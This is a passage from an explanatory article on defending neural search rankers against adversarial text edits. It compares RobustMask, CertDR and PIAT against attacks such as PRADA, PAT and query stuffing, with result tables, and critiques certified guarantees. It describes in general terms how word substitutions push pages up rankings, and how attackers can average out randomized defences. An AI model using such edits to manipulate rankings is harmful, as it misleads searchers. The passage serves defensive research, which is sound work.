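| Training with shifted embeddings | 73.8% | 75.6% | 31.7% | 38.1% |
| Training on PAT's edited texts | 57.1% | 43.9% | 26.8% | 31.0% |
| RobustMask, 30% of words hidden | 64.3% | 31.7% | 12.2% | 38.1% |
| RobustMask, 60% hidden | 33.3% | 22.0% | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| RobustMask, 90% hidden | 11.9% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 23.8% |

RobustMask helped against all four attacks here, and hiding more words generally helped more. But against PRADA, a ranker trained on PAT's edited texts did slightly better than RobustMask at 30% or 60% masking, though only by one to three attacks.

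The results for entering the top 20 are less favourable to RobustMask. PAT succeeded in 24.4% of cases without the defence, 26.8% with 60% of the words hidden and 24.4% with 90% hidden, so RobustMask gave no protection against PAT at those settings. With 30% hidden, query stuffing succeeded in 81.0% of cases. According to the paper's introduction, the defence reduces PRADA's success rate to 16.7%, but neither table of results contains this figure.

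The strongest protection may have reduced search quality by an amount that the paper doesn't fully report. On MS MARCO, hiding 60% of the words lowered the mean reciprocal rank only from 34.3 to 34.1 (on a scale of 100), a much smaller loss than CertDR's. With 90% hidden, no attack on the dense retriever BGE brought a target into the top ten, but a ranker that ignored the documents would achieve the same. The main comparison of search quality stops at 60% and has no row for BGE with hidden words.

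Averaging also slows ranking. With 50 copies of each of 100 candidates, the ranker runs 5,000 times per query instead of 100. Liu and colleagues found little difference in search quality between 50, 100 and 200 copies, and point out that a system can score the copies in parallel.

Random masking can also look stronger than it is, because an attacker who gets a different random score each time can't easily tell which edits help. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) found that a randomly masked classifier resisted attacks best when it used only one masked copy per prediction, and became more vulnerable as it averaged more copies. The paper concludes that most of the apparent robustness came from confusing the attacker's search.

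Zeng and colleagues saw a related effect in RanMASK. With the same masking, accuracy on news articles under attack by TextFooler was 55.1% when the masked copies voted on the label and 42.7% when the system averaged the model's raw outputs. Votes often stay the same after a small edit, so a greedy attacker often cannot tell which edits help. A fair test of RobustMask would therefore need an attacker who averages out the noise before deciding which edits to keep.

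### Adversarial training

Most other defences try to make the ranker itself less sensitive. In adversarial training, developers attack the ranker during training and teach it to rank the altered documents correctly. This needs no averaging at search time, but it offers no proof that a new attack will fail. It can also reduce search quality on unaltered documents.

Perturbation-invariant adversarial training (PIAT), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to reduce this loss. The team divides a ranker's errors into two groups: documents it already ranks wrongly, and documents it ranks correctly but that an allowed edit could move. The training objective has one term for each:

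$$L = \lambda L_{\text{nat}} + (1 - \lambda) L_{\text{adv}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on labelled pairs. The second penalises the difference between the ranker's list for the original candidates and its list after PRADA has edited some of them. The target is the ranker's own list for the original texts, so this term needs no relevance labels. The team generated attacks for 100,000 training queries, with ten documents each, and set λ to 0.5.

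The simplest version of the second term compares the two sets of scores. Liu and colleagues argue that this penalises the worst case too little. If a document jumps from the bottom to the top, every other document moves down only one place and the scores as a whole change little. Their other versions compare how the two lists are ordered.

The table shows results for BERT on MS MARCO passages. The middle columns give the mean reciprocal rank, and the last gives the share of targets that rose at all. The PIAT row reports the order-based version with the lowest attack success.

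| Training or defence | Original passages | After PRADA's edits | Targets that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.383 | 0.323 | 92.1% |
| Random synonyms added to training | 0.371 | 0.332 | 63.2% |
| CertDR | 0.320 | 0.303 | 56.9% (certified queries only) |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.374 | 0.345 | 55.1% |
| PIAT | 0.389 | 0.373 | 36.1% |

PIAT more than halved the attack's success and slightly improved search on the original passages, though part of that improvement may come from the extra unlabelled documents used in training. The team trained and tested PIAT against the same attack, which they acknowledge as a limitation. In the RobustMask tests, training with shifted embeddings halved PRADA's success but raised that of natural collisions from 51.2% to 75.6%, which suggests that protection against one attack may not carry over to others.

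When BM25 ranked the passages edited to fool BERT, 56.4% of the targets rose. A success rate of about half is therefore possible without an effective attack on the ranker being tested, perhaps because each list contained nine edited passages and some rose when others fell.

Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) later extended the approach to dense retrievers in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*. They trained models of many sizes, with up to 87 million parameters. After adversarial training, robustness to attacks improved predictably with more parameters and data, though it depended more on the amount of data, while ordinary search quality depended more on model size. They estimate that improving both by 10% in a retriever with 7 billion parameters would take 175 billion parameters and ten times the data, but this extrapolates far beyond the models they tested.

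The proposed method adjusts λ continuously instead of fixing it. At each step, it estimates how far the model is from the best available compromise between search quality and robustness, and shifts the weight towards whichever is lagging. Within a certain range, this made scaling as much as 2.5 times as efficient as standard training.

In 2026, Tamber and colleagues argued for studying adversarial training across retrievers, rerankers, generative language models and reward models (which score a language model's answers), because similar edits fool all of them. They found that word replacements suggested by a masked language model read much better than those chosen by gradients and still fooled the models. A ranker trained only on the gibberish that gradient-based attacks produce might therefore be poorly prepared for edits that readers are less likely to notice.

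### When a guarantee covers too much

A larger certified budget is not always better. Bounds like RobustMask's cover every substitution within the budget, including those that change a page's meaning. They can therefore prevent a page from rising in the ranking when it should, as in the earlier example where changing "licence" to "passport" made a page a good answer. A 17-word budget leaves much more room for such edits. For example, the writer of a page about passport photos could replace nine words with the whole first sentence of the passport passage.

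A certificate for *R* words is also impossible when the ranker scores pages separately and a page below rank *K* differs from one in the top *K* by only *R* words. An attacker could edit the lower page to match the higher one, and the two would then get the same score. Pages built from a template, such as those giving each country's passport rules, often differ by only a few words.

Zeng and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They write that people should judge whether an edit changes a text's meaning, and that an edit which changes the correct label shouldn't count as an attack. Their definition therefore requires edits to be imperceptible and limits how many words they can change. Their proof uses only the word limit, so it also covers edits that the definition excludes.

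The usual measure of certified rankers, the share of queries that are certified, has a related weakness. In the CertDR and RobustMask papers, a query can count as certified even if its ranking is bad, whereas Levine and Feizi count an image as certified only if the classifier's label is correct. A ranker that ignored the text and always gave the same ten pages a score of 1 and every other page a score of 0 would have certified top-10 robustness for every query. Researchers could instead count only queries for which the top *K* documents are at least as relevant as those below them. That would exclude certificates for bad rankings, but it wouldn't solve the problem of edits that make a lower page relevant.

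A narrower guarantee could cover only substitutions that human readers had approved for the particular sentence. CertDR's method could provide this if people checked its substitution lists in context. Keeping a page's rank unchanged would then usually be correct. But the proof would not apply if the attacker used a word that the readers had not approved.
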